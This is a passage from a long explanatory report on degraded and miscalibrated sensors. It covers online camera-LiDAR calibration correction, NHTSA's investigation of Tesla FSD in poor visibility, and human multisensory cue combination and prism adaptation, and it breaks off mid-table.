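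A second network therefore compares each new estimate with the current calibration and recent estimates, then keeps or replaces the calibration. Training penalizes a change that worsens the calibration three times as heavily as it rewards an equally large improvement, and adds a small penalty for every replacement. The trained network accepted 9.7% of the estimates. A fixed BEVFusion detector scored 1.43 mAP higher with this policy than when it adopted every new estimate.

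That comparison shows the value of being selective, not how much of the lost performance came back. The remaining errors were still substantial. The study combines rotation and position errors into one score,

E = (rotation error / 5 degrees) + (position error / 0.25 metres)

and its average under lasting changes was 1.46. An error of 3.7 degrees and 18 centimetres would give about that value. Even camera errors of up to 3 degrees clearly lowered detection scores in the tests by Kårefjärds and colleagues.

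In *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, Ma and Yan (2026) tested a corrector that adjusts the calibration until edges in the LiDAR data line up with edges in the image. When the injected errors were small, averaging 1.25 degrees, a correction from a single frame increased the rotation error to 6.24 degrees. Leaves, shadows and road markings also produce edges in the image, so the calibration that best aligned the edges was often wrong.

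Combining 20 frames only partly helped with severe errors. It reduced the rotation error by 2.5 degrees but increased the position error by 18 centimetres, so it would have looked successful if only rotation had been tested.

The researchers then used the corrected calibration to estimate a vehicle's path from camera and LiDAR data across 15 recordings with no error, a small error or a severe error.

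| Calibration used | Error in the estimated path |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 7.46 m |
| Always corrected | 20.47 m |
| True calibration | 4.52 m |

Using the true calibration reduced the error by about 3 metres on average, whereas applying every correction increased it by 13 metres. Path estimation is especially vulnerable because each position builds on the previous one, so mistakes accumulate. An object detector that processes each frame independently would probably be affected less.

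The harm is hard to notice from inside the car because the path estimator's usual measure of fit was slightly better for the calibration that produced the worst path. That measure, the distance in pixels between projected and observed points, was 1.94 with every correction applied, 1.97 without correction and 1.98 with the true calibration.

Ma and Yan also looked for a confidence threshold that would separate good corrections from bad ones. No threshold they tried met their safety limit while still accepting a useful share of the 2,748 candidate corrections. The final policy therefore rejected every correction and gave the same result as leaving the calibration unchanged.

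These results come from an unusually weak corrector, so they don't rule out online correction. The alignment step in MambaFusion, for example, roughly halved the loss from a 2-degree error. But the results from the weak corrector do suggest an easy test to run before putting any corrector in a car, starting it from the true calibration. In Ma and Yan's calibration set, all 916 corrections to an already correct calibration made it worse.

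### Choosing a response

Correcting the calibration is only one of the possible responses, and each depends on something else still working.

| Response | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the sensor | The system has identified the faulty sensor and can work without it | The detector collapses, or useful data are lost |
| Correct the calibration | The error is constant and the estimate is better than the stored value | The correction increases the error |
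| Slow down | The system can still detect obstacles at shorter range | A following vehicle doesn't slow down in time |
| Hand over to the driver | The driver is attentive and has time to act | The driver reacts too late |
| Stop | The car can still find a safe place, or can at least brake in its lane | The stopped car becomes an obstacle |

Dropping a sensor is safe only if engineers have tested the system without it. BEVFusion-MIT collapses without LiDAR, so switching off a slightly displaced LiDAR would do more harm than the displacement. Whether to drop a sensor also depends on how severe the fault is. Paek and Kong's system did better with a damaged LiDAR than with none, while MoME did better without LiDAR than with LiDAR crosstalk. Uncertainty-weighted fusion can reduce the influence of noisy data without dropping the sensor, but it does not correct a constant displacement.

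Slowing down is useful even before the system has identified the fault, because it reduces the distance at which the car needs to see. A car that travels at speed v, starts to brake after a delay t and decelerates at a rate a needs a distance of

v · t + v² / (2a)

to stop. Suppose fog limits reliable detection to 40 metres and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the system brakes after half a second, the highest safe speed is 69 kilometres per hour. If it hands over to a driver who needs three seconds to start braking, that speed drops to 37. A handover at 69 kilometres per hour would therefore come too late for an obstacle at the edge of the visible range. It's safer for the car to start slowing when it detects the fault, then alert the driver while it does so.

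Another weakness of handing control to the driver is that, in fog or glare, the driver may see little better than the cameras. A miscalibrated LiDAR, by contrast, does not impair the driver's view of the road.

### The Tesla investigation

US investigators are examining these problems in Teslas driven on public roads with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise. In mid-2021 Tesla began to phase out radar and rely on cameras alone. It also updated new and existing cars with software meant to detect when the camera view has become too poor and warn the driver.

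The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024. According to its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. Its closing summary of the first stage (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, that may involve a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail, said that the investigation now covered 3.2 million vehicles and that NHTSA was looking into six more crashes.

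NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, but the analysis isn't a finding that a defect exists. The agency calls the failure an "alleged defect" and says that the crash data "raise concerns". It is more definite about the individual crashes it reviewed, saying that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

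The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Outsiders can check little of this because nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's page for the case were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

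Tesla says publicly that cameras are enough. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, so Tesla turned radar off. Radar could have this effect if the system weighted it badly, or if it had errors that averaging doesn't remove, such as false echoes from a bridge.

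Besides any accuracy it adds in good conditions, a second kind of sensor can help reveal when the cameras are failing. Fog or dust can degrade every camera on a car at once, and comparing the cameras with one another can't reveal a problem they all share. Radar is much less sensitive to fog and dust, so a vehicle that appears on radar but not in the images would be evidence of a problem. NHTSA didn't claim in its March summary that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

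Tesla also began work on an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 Tesla said that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminated the loss of performance from glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

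### The regulator's questions as a checklist

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One question divides the response to poor visibility into separate intervals, and an assessor could use the same intervals for any system that may have to return control to a driver.

| What NHTSA asks for | What an assessor can learn from it |
|---|---|
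| Time from when the obscured view first appears to when the system recognises it | How long the car drives on bad data without any response |
| Time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | Whether the system waits too long for more evidence |
| Time from first detection to the driver's alert | Whether the system holds back a warning it could already give |
| Time from the alert to disengagement | How long the driver has to take over |
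| Any braking, slowing or steering at or before disengagement | Whether the car uses that time to reduce the danger |

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). Its system takes 2.5 seconds to recognise fog and another half-second to alert the driver, who starts to brake three seconds after the alert. By then the car has covered 180 metres, and it needs another 75 to stop at 6 metres per second squared, making 255 metres in total. If the car starts to slow at 3 metres per second squared as soon as it recognises the fog, and keeps doing so until the driver brakes, the total falls to about 193 metres. An assessor can't see this difference from any single interval, so should measure all of them in the same test, along with the car's speed.

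NHTSA separately asks Tesla for data on drivers' reaction times, and asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert may annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen could miss it, and the time between the alert and disengagement would then be of little use.

Short recognition times also mean little without error counts. A system could recognise fog almost instantly if its alarm threshold were low enough, but it would then brake or sound alerts on clear roads. NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and missed cases. It also asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce unnecessary braking caused the system to miss more real cases of poor visibility, which is the same trade-off as in the two-sensor test. Another question is about conditions that the system can't recognise at all, which have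 no recognition time to measure.

NHTSA also asks about a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency considers it particularly relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title alone is not evidence of what Tesla concluded. NHTSA asks Tesla whether several public statements are accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it can operate "in all conditions".

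Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. The article also reports that on October 13 a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash can't yet be counted as another case of the alleged defect.

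## How people combine cues that are degraded or in conflict

When fog or darkness obscures a person's view, hearing and touch still work. Ernst (2006) points out that when two senses measure the same thing and one is missing or degraded, the other can stand in for it. Perception researchers have measured how closely people follow inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to the less variable sense, when both senses are available.

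### The cue-conflict method

The cue-conflict method measures how much weight people give to vision and touch by making the two senses disagree slightly. If someone looks at a block while holding it and correctly judges it to be 55 millimetres tall, researchers can't tell from the answer how much each sense contributed, because both senses agree.

1. Test each sense alone. The participant repeatedly judges which of two objects is taller, one of fixed height and one that varies. The threshold T is how much taller the second object must be for the participant to call it taller 84% of the time. It equals √2 times the standard deviation of a single height estimate, because both objects produce a noisy estimate.
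2. Predict the weight of vision from the two thresholds: w_V = T_H² / (T_V² + T_H²), where H stands for touch.
3. Present an object whose visible height S_V differs from its felt height S_H. Find the ordinary object, with equal visible and felt heights, that seems equally tall.
4. Calculate the actual weight from the height of that match: w_V = (match − S_H) / (S_V − S_H).

Suppose an object looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52. If it seems as tall as an ordinary 57-millimetre object, vision has a weight of 5/6, or 0.83. From the thresholds for vision alone (T_V) and touch alone (T_H), the researchers can also predict the threshold for both senses together, T_V·T_H / √(T_V² + T_H²), and compare it with the measured one. Neither the predicted weight nor the predicted threshold is fitted to the two-sense data.

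When people compare two objects, a constant bias in one sense largely cancels out. If everything feels 2 millimetres too tall, both objects are affected equally. The method therefore tests how people weight their senses and how precise their estimates are, but not whether those estimates are correct.

### Sight and touch

*Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002) reports the best-known test, in which four people judged the height of a simulated ridge. They saw it in 3D through stereo glasses, as a pattern of dots raised 3 centimetres above a background, and felt it between finger and thumb through two motorised devices that pushed back wherever the ridge should be. To degrade vision, the researchers moved the dots randomly in depth, over a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 3-centimetre step.

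The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's average height of 55 millimetres. The threshold for vision rose from about 4% without noise to 20% with the most noise. The predictions below are based on these rounded figures.

| Visual noise | Vision alone | Touch alone | Predicted weight of vision | Predicted threshold with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.82 | 2.0 mm |
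| 200% | 11.0 mm | 4.7 mm | 0.15 | 4.3 mm |

The visible and felt heights then differed by up to 6 millimetres, and none of the participants noticed. As the noise increased, their matches moved from the visible height towards the felt height, much as predicted. Ernst and Banks also found that the thresholds with both senses were similar to the predicted ones. At the lowest and highest noise levels, though, the predicted threshold is only 8 to 10% below that of the better sense, so the large change in weights is stronger evidence there. The thresholds are a stronger test at intermediate noise, where the two senses are about equally reliable and the predicted reduction is nearly 29%.

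The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, and each object appeared for only one second. Participants must have reweighted the senses within that second, with no feedback on their answers. Ernst and Banks suggest how the brain could do this without calculating variances. Suppose each neuron in a group responds most strongly to one height. A clear image produces a sharp peak of activity across the group, while a noisy image produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the visual pattern by the corresponding pattern for touch, the combined peak lies closer to the sharper of the two.

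### Sight and sound

A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet's mouth because people locate things much better by eye than by ear. If the effect depends on which sense is more reliable, blurring the image enough should reverse it. *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration* (Alais and Burr, 2004) tested this with brief blobs of light and clicks from loudspeakers. Participants located the smallest blobs with an error of about 1 degree, the clicks with about 6, and the largest, blurriest blobs with about 20. Weighting each cue by the inverse of its squared error would give vision a weight of 0.97 for the smallest blobs and 0.08 for the largest.

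In one experiment, a blob of light appeared up to 5 degrees to one side and a click came from the same distance to the other side. The combined event seemed to come from near the light when the blob was small, from roughly midway between the two when it was 32 degrees wide, and from near the click when it was 64 degrees wide.

Such extreme blur was needed partly because the clicks were unusually hard to locate. Their only directional cue was the difference in arrival time between the ears, which made hearing about one-sixth as accurate as normal. Alais and Burr estimate that a blur of 10 degrees would probably be enough with natural sounds.

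Vision also gets worse briefly whenever the eyes jump to a new target. *Fusion of visual and auditory stimuli during saccades* (2007) reports that people rely more on sound around the time of these jumps, and that they locate a combined flash and sound more precisely than either alone.

### Combining or choosing

Intermediate judgements don't prove that people combine their senses on each trial. Suppose vision has an error of 1 and touch an error of 2, so the best weight for vision is 0.8. For small conflicts, a participant who used only vision on two-thirds of trials and only touch on the rest would choose nearly the same match as someone who combined both senses with that weight on every trial. Even participants who always chose their more reliable sense could produce a smooth average curve if they switched from one sense to the other at different noise levels.

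Precision separates these strategies.

| Strategy | Error |
|---|---|
| Best weighted average | 0.89 |
| Vision on every trial | 1.00 |
| Vision on two-thirds of trials, touch on the rest | 1.41 |

Only the weighted average is more precise than the better sense alone, and its standard deviation is only 11% lower. Even if a participant gave 250 numerical estimates in each condition, the standard deviation of each set would be uncertain by about 4.5%, and the difference between the two by about 6%. "Left" or "right" answers carry less information than numbers, so detecting an 11% improvement in one person takes a great many trials.

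Alais and Burr therefore compared precision at the blob size where vision and hearing were most nearly equal. Averaged over six people, the mean of the two single-sense errors was 1.425 times the error with both senses, almost exactly the 1.414 they predicted. This comparison overstates the benefit of combining the senses, because someone who always used the better sense would also have a lower error than the mean.

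In the stricter comparison, the group also did better with both senses than with each person's better sense alone (p = 0.01). The paper reports that two of the six participants individually did significantly better than with their best sense, but only one of the six p-values it lists is below 0.05, and the highest is 0.5. None of the six differed significantly from the optimal prediction. These data therefore can't establish that every participant gained from having both senses.

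### When one cue disagrees with the rest

Vision alone supplies many cues to depth, including texture, shading, motion and the difference between the two eyes' views. In *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) proposed that people take a weighted average of these cues, adjust the weights to the scene, and discount any cue that disagrees too much with the others.

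In one experiment, participants compared the depths of two simulated cylinders covered with spots and rocking back and forth. In one cylinder, the texture (the spots' shapes) indicated a slightly different depth from the motion, which allowed the experimenters to measure the weight participants gave each cue. In one series of trials, perceived depth rose by 0.46 centimetres for every extra centimetre indicated by texture, so texture had a weight of 0.46. Making the spots' shapes or paths irregular lowered the weight of the affected cue.

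Sometimes the two weights then added up to much less than 1. Landy and colleagues suggest that participants had begun to rely on other cues, such as the visible flatness of the screen. An experimenter who assumed that the weights always add up to 1 would have missed this.

The paper also distinguishes a missing cue from a cue that indicates no depth. Closing one eye removes the difference between the two views, but the world doesn't look flat. The visual system evidently doesn't average in a depth of zero for the missing cue, which is what the fixed-weight system did with its dead sensor in the earlier wall example.

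The proposal to discount discrepant cues comes from robust statistics, which studies estimates that stay accurate when a few values are badly wrong. Suppose three equally weighted cues indicate a depth of 10 and a fourth indicates 10 + d. A plain average moves by d/4, however large d becomes. A robust estimate moves by about the same amount while d is small, but moves back towards 10 as d grows beyond the range of normal disagreements. When all the cues are sound, the robust estimate is slightly noisier than the plain average.

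In 1995 this argument was mainly theoretical, and the influence curve in the paper was hypothetical. An earlier experiment seemed to contradict the argument. In 1986, Dosher, Sperling and Wurst found that fixed weights fitted judgements well, even when the cues conflicted strongly. Landy and colleagues call this result surprising and point out that participants reported only which way an object was rotating, not how deep it looked. They also suggest that there may have been too few cues for one to stand out as wrong.

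### One source or two

With only two cues, a large disagreement doesn't show which one to discount. It may also mean that neither is wrong, because the signals came from different things. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built a model of an observer who considers this possibility. Given a flash and a sound, the observer works out the probability that they share a source:

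P = p · L₁ / (p · L₁ + (1 − p) · L₂)

Here p is the prior probability of a common source, meaning the observer's belief before the flash and sound arrive. L₁ is the probability density of the two readings if they share a source, and L₂ is their density if they don't. Let vision have an error of σ_V and hearing an error of σ_A. The observer also expects sources to lie near straight ahead, with a spread of σ_P. If the flash appears straight ahead and the sound seems to come from d degrees to one side, the ratio of the two densities is

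L₁/L₂ = √(VA/D) · exp(−(d²/2) · (V/D − 1/A))

with V = σ_V² + σ_P², A = σ_A² + σ_P² and D = σ_V²σ_A² + σ_V²σ_P² + σ_A²σ_P².

Suppose σ_V is 2 degrees, σ_A is 8 and σ_P is 15. Then V = 229, A = 289 and D = 15,556, which gives

L₁/L₂ = 2.06 · exp(−0.00563 · d²)

With even prior odds (p = 0.5), P is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio. At 5 degrees the ratio is 1.79, so P is 1.79/2.79 = 0.64. At 25 degrees the ratio is 0.061, so P is 0.06.

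To locate the sound, the observer averages two estimates, weighting each by the probability that it applies:

ŝ_A = P · ŝ_one + (1 − P) · ŝ_two

If there is one source, the best estimate is 0.058d, which combines both readings with the expectation that sources lie near the centre. If there are two, the flash is irrelevant and the best estimate is 0.779d. The last column below shows how far the flash shifts the estimate from 0.779d.

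| Disagreement d | Probability of one source | Estimated direction of sound | Pull of the flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.67 | 0° | 0° |
| 5° | 0.64 | 1.6° | 2.3° |
| 10° | 0.54 | 3.9° | 3.9° |
| 15° | 0.37 | 7.7° | 4.0° |
| 20° | 0.18 | 13.0° | 2.6° |
| 25° | 0.06 | 18.4° | 1.0° |

As the disagreement between the two signals grows, the pull of one on the other first increases and then fades. Landy and colleagues had proposed this pattern for a discrepant depth cue. In this model, it results from uncertainty about whether the two signals come from the same source.

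Poor hearing makes separate sources harder to detect. If the auditory error in the example were 2 degrees instead of 8, the probability of a common source at a disagreement of 10 degrees would fall from 0.54 to 0.01. Lowering the prior p from 0.5 to 0.28 also reduces the probability of a common source, from 0.64 to 0.41 at a disagreement of 5 degrees.

Körding and colleagues tested the model on 19 people, who saw flashes and heard bursts of noise at five positions between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right. After each trial, participants pressed one button to report where they had seen the flash and another to report where they had heard the sound. The model, which had four adjustable values, explained 97% of the variance in the group's responses. It fitted individual participants better than a model that always combined the signals, by an average of 311 units of log likelihood, and better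 than one that never combined them, by an average of 25. Even the smaller difference is decisive, because each unit multiplies the odds against the worse model by about 2.7.

The much smaller gap for the second model suggests that these participants mostly treated the signals as separate. Their average fitted value of p was only 0.28. This was a reasonable belief, because the researchers chose the two positions independently and the positions coincided in only a fifth of the combinations.

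The model also accounts for an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which participants said whether a light and a sound had a common source and then pointed to the sound. When they reported separate sources, they tended to point slightly too far from the light. Körding and colleagues explain this as a selection effect. Random error makes some sounds seem closer to the light than they are and others farther away. Participants are more likely to report separate sources when the sound seems farther away, so those trials contain more errors away from the light than toward it. The model explained 87% of the variance in these pointing biases and 72% of the variance in the reports of a common source.

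Timing also provides evidence that two signals share a source. Ghosh and Butler describe a model that compares the timing of two signals and measures their correlation and delay. The model reproduces both near-optimal combination and its breakdown when the signals are out of step. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (Liu, Huang and Zeng, 2026) reviews similar evidence from the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that a fake hand is their own when they see it stroked in time with their real one. The illusion is weaker the farther apart the hands are. It remains unclear whether the brain explicitly represents the probability of a common source or produces the same behaviour in some other way.

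People may also change strategy when a conflict persists. In *Multisensory Perception of Contradictory Information in an Environment of Varying Reliability* (2017), Nikouei Mahani, Sheybani and colleagues always placed a sound 4 degrees to the left of a cloud of dots, which was tightly clustered in some trials and widely scattered in others. With scattered dots, judgements moved towards the sound in the second half of the session, but with clustered dots they stayed near the visual position. Nikouei Mahani and colleagues conclude that participants had stopped combining the signals and started choosing the more reliable one. The shift was only just significant (p = 0.043), so the evidence for this change is modest. Participants were less confident with scattered dots, but their confidence didn't change between the two halves.

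### Departures from the optimal rule

In some experiments, people have not weighted cues according to their reliability. Participants in a study by Battaglia and colleagues, for example, relied on vision more than its reliability justified. Alais and Burr suggest several possible reasons, including that the conflict always ran in the same direction, which could have led participants to recalibrate. Alais and Burr's own participants had also trained extensively on the hearing task and were told to imagine a ball hitting the screen, which may have encouraged them to use both senses. Their near-optimal weighting therefore doesn't show that untrained people would weight cues as well.

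As in the earlier example of two sensors, moderately wrong weights reduce precision only slightly. A person can therefore give one sense clearly too much weight and still be nearly as precise as possible, and researchers who measured only precision would judge the result near-optimal.

Precision can also fall short of the prediction. Alais and Burr suggest that the brain may add noise when it combines the senses, or that the senses' errors may be correlated. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce the greatest possible gain from 29% to 19%. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute unless researchers measure the extra noise or the correlation separately. The setting also matters. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that earlier experiments had found nearly optimal combination of sight and touch with stimuli that coincided in space.

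People usually give more weight to the more precise sense, and young children are the clearest exception. In *Young Children Do Not Integrate Visual and Haptic Form Information* (2008), Gori, Del Viva, Sandini and Burr found that children under about eight relied almost entirely on touch to judge size and on vision to judge orientation, even when the other sense was much more precise. Children aged eight to ten combined the two much as adults do.

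In a later review, Alais and Burr (2019) offer the explanation that growing children must constantly tune their senses against one another and can't usefully combine two senses until that calibration is complete. The earlier calculation of when a shift does more harm than a loss supports part of this argument, because relying on the less precise sense alone can be better than averaging the two if the other is biased enough. Negen and colleagues also link such biases to weaker cue combination in both adults and children.

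## How people adapt when a sense is displaced or lost

Prism glasses shift everything the wearer sees to one side, for example by 10 degrees. The picture stays sharp, so vision is about as reliable as before, but now biased. As with a displaced sensor, reweighting can limit the effect of this bias, but only recalibration removes it while keeping vision in use.

The wearer could judge where their hand is by relying less on sight and more on the feel of the arm, but weighting the two equally would still leave half of the shift. Reweighting doesn't help with a lamp across the room, because the wearer can see it but not touch it and so has no second cue to its position.

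A single sense can carry information about its own noise but not its own bias. Hong, Badde and Landy (2021) point out in *Causal inference regulates audiovisual spatial recalibration via its influence on audiovisual perception* that only a systematic disagreement between cues reveals inaccuracy.

People adapt in ways that suit the type of error. When they grasp surfaces whose slant they misjudge by a constant amount, they quickly adjust the angle of the hand. When a cue's errors vary from one object to the next, people gradually give that cue less weight. Van Beers, van Mierlo and colleagues (2011), in *Reweighting visual cues by touch*, also conclude that a visual cue's weight depends on its accuracy as well as its variance.

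### Pointing through prisms

Hermann von Helmholtz developed the prism experiment in the nineteenth century. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* (Petitet, O’Reilly and O’Shea, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Participants point at a target without prism glasses, then with them, then without them again. If the prisms shift the view to the right, the first attempts land too far right. Participants who can see where their finger lands soon correct the error. When they take the glasses off, they miss to the left. This after-effect shows that adaptation involves more than a deliberate decision to aim elsewhere.

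*Spatial attention and representation of time intervals in childhood* reports that a group of children adapted to prisms that shifted their view to the right. Their average error fell from 1.25 degrees in the first three trials with the prisms to 0.03 degrees in the last three, regardless of age.

When people first point at a target through prisms, they usually miss by less than the prisms shift their view. Pochopien, Spang and colleagues (2017), in *On the Mechanics of Immediate Corrections and Aftereffects in Prism Adaptation*, found a reason for this in three experiments with 73 people. In one experiment, eight people wore prisms with a 14.2-degree shift, and their first error was about 72% of the shift in a lit room and 83 to 86% in the dark. In the light, people turn their heads slightly towards the shifted scene without noticing. If the head turns 4 degrees, the eyes need to turn only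 another 10 to look at the target, and someone who believes their head is straight will point about 10 degrees off. Pochopien and colleagues suggest that the brain attributes part of the shift to an unnoticed head or eye movement because it has good reason to assume that the room has stayed still.

The after-effect in the same experiment was only 28 to 37% of the shift, or about 4 to 5 degrees. In another experiment, in the dark, most of the change was in the felt position of the arm used for pointing. The other arm showed no correction, which is evidence against a general shift in how participants perceived space.

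### Fast and slow learning

Petitet and colleagues illustrate the traditional two-process account of prism adaptation with a rifle whose sight is misaligned. The shooter can aim to the left of the target, which works immediately but leaves the sight crooked, or can realign the sight. In prism experiments, deliberate aiming corrects much of the early error, while slower realignment produces most of the after-effect. Mental arithmetic disrupts error correction, which is consistent with part of it taking conscious effort. After-effects can also develop when experimenters increase the visual shift so gradually that participants make no measurable pointing errors, so realignment doesn't depend on seeing a miss.

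Petitet and colleagues favour models in which several systems learn from the same error at different speeds. With a fast correction f, a slow correction s and a prism shift of 10 degrees, the error on each trial is

e = 10 − f − s

and after each trial both corrections change:

f → A_f · f + B_f · e, and s → A_s · s + B_s · e

A is the share of a correction that survives to the next trial, and B is the share of the error that the system learns. As an illustration, the fast system might have A = 0.9 and B = 0.5, and the slow system A = 0.999 and B = 0.02. After the prisms come off, the participant points 20 times without seeing the result, so the corrections decay and neither system learns anything new.

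| Trials with prisms | Error still left | After-effect at once | After-effect 20 trials later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.4° | 8.6° | 2.0° |
| 150 | 1.0° | 9.0° | 4.3° |
| 500 | 0.5° | 9.5° | 7.0° |

Pointing looks nearly as accurate after 30 trials as after 500, but the correction after 30 trials fades much more easily. Inoue and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with the same numbers of trials, and they needed a third, even slower system to explain the results after 500. The immediate after-effect in the invented model is too large; in Pochopien's tests, it was only about a third of the shift. The model also doesn't account for the unnoticed head turn or for people's ability to stop aiming to one side once they know that the glasses are off.

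Some of the after-effect of prism adaptation can outlast an unrelated task. *Prism adaptation does not alter configural processing of faces* reports that left-shifting prisms changed the average pointing error from −0.2 to 4.9 degrees, and that the error was still 3.6 degrees after participants completed a face-perception task.

### What active movement contributes

People seem to adapt much more strongly when they move their own arm. According to Petitet and colleagues, after-effects appear when participants move their arm themselves while wearing prisms, but not when someone else moves it. In a voluntary movement, the brain uses the motor command to predict where the hand will go, and the difference between that prediction and what the person sees and feels can drive learning. When someone else moves the arm, there is no motor command to base a prediction on.

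Adaptation probably doesn't always require active movement. In 1963 Wallach, Kravitz and Lindauer reported that people adapted rapidly while standing still and looking at their own legs through prisms. The participants could still compare where they saw their legs with where they felt them. Active movement may therefore be an especially good source of error signals, but not the only one.

### Turning the world upside down

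The psychologist George Stratton tested a far larger disturbance on himself in the 1890s. He covered one eye and wore a tube of lenses over the other that rotated the image 180 degrees, swapping up with down and left with right. His longer experiment lasted eight days, and he wore a blindfold whenever the lenses were off. At first he reached in the wrong direction, but he gradually learned to move around the house and use his hands.

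Stratton's reports of what he saw are harder to interpret. Everything seemed the right way up while he pictured his body where he now saw it, but inverted when he slipped back into picturing it in its old position. After he removed the lenses, the room looked bewildering for several hours, though not exactly upside down. Later accounts often simplified this to the claim that the world comes to look upright again.

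Linden and colleagues tested that claim in *The myth of upright vision* (1999). Four people wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. They quickly learned to act on what they saw, but none reported that the world had turned upright. The researchers also used shading as a less direct test. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is brighter at the top looks like a bump, or like a dent if the image is inverted. The participants' judgements of shape continued to follow the inverted image. Brain scans showed no change in how early visual areas map the image.

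A study of four people can't rule out rare exceptions or changes that take longer than ten days. But it shows that people can reach and walk again while the image still looks inverted, because recalibrating the link between sight and movement was enough for both.

### Which sense gives way

When sight and another sense disagree persistently, changing either could remove the conflict. Researchers long assumed that vision stays fixed and the other sense adapts. Three newer models give different rules for how much each sense changes. Let x_V and x_A be the locations that sight and hearing indicate, w_V the reliability-based weight of vision, and α a learning rate. Each model then shifts hearing after a trial by a different amount:

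reliability-based: α · w_V · (x_V − x_A)

fixed-ratio: α_A · (x_V − x_A)

causal inference: α · (ŝ_A − x_A)

In the fixed-ratio model, α_A is specific to hearing and doesn't change with reliability. In the causal-inference model, ŝ_A is the final perceived location of the sound, after allowing for the chance that sight and sound had different sources.

*Visual–Haptic Adaptation Is Determined by Relative Reliability* (Burge, Girshick and Banks, 2010) tested the reliability-based model with surfaces that people could see and touch. The researchers first measured the reliability of each sense alone, then made the seen slant differ from the felt slant. According to Motor Chauvinist's blog post *Visual dominance is an unreliable hypothesis* (2010), vision was three times as reliable as touch in one condition and a third as reliable in another. The model predicts that vision will account for 25%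 of the total change in the first case and 75% in the second. The results followed this pattern, which contradicts the idea that vision never adapts. Motor Chauvinist also notes that responses varied more when vision was unreliable, even though the experiment was meant to balance the two conditions.

Zaidel, Turner and Angelaki (2011), in *Multisensory calibration is independent of cue reliability*, obtained a different result with people and monkeys judging whether they were moving to the left or right of straight ahead. A moving platform stimulated the vestibular system, the balance organs of the inner ear, while moving dots gave a visual direction of travel. The two directions differed by 10 degrees, according to the review *Walking humans and running mice*. The researchers varied the reliability of vision by changing how many dots moved together, and tested each sense alone before and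 after a block of conflicting trials. This kind of recalibration usually takes about an hour, according to *Cross-Modal Plasticity during Self-Motion Perception*.

Vision and the vestibular sense both changed in the direction that reduced the 10-degree conflict between them. The vestibular sense changed 1.75 times as much as vision in people and 2.30 times as much in monkeys, regardless of which sense was more reliable. At the human ratio, removing the whole conflict would take a vestibular change of 6.4 degrees and a visual change of 3.6 degrees. Zaidel and colleagues argue that a fixed ratio is sensible if it reflects a long-term estimate of each sense's accuracy. For example, fog makes vision less precise but is no reason to think the eyes have become misaligned.

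Hong and colleagues then compared all three models in six people. Participants saw a brief cluster of blobs and heard a burst of noise from a loudspeaker behind the screen. The blobs had a horizontal spread of 1.1, 5.4 or 8.7 degrees, which made vision more reliable than hearing at the smallest spread, about equally reliable at the middle one and less reliable at the largest. They first found where each person perceived the sights and sounds as aligned, then added a constant offset. In pilot tests without this adjustment, they had found no significant recalibration, probably because people's existing biases interfered with the small offset.

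Hearing changed much more than vision, but the effect of visual reliability on that change differed between people. In three participants, hearing changed most when visual reliability was at the medium level. In two it changed more as visual reliability fell, and in one it changed less. The reliability-based model allows only the last pattern, and the fixed-ratio model predicts no effect of reliability.

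Causal inference can produce a peak in the middle. Suppose a flash appears straight ahead and a sound seems to come from 15 degrees to one side. Hearing has an error of 5 degrees, and the other assumptions are the same as in the earlier flash-and-sound example, with even odds of a common source.

| Error of vision | Probability of one source | Offset times weight of vision | Pull of the flash on the sound |
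|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.06 | 14.4° | 0.8° |
| 5° | 0.25 | 7.5° | 1.6° |
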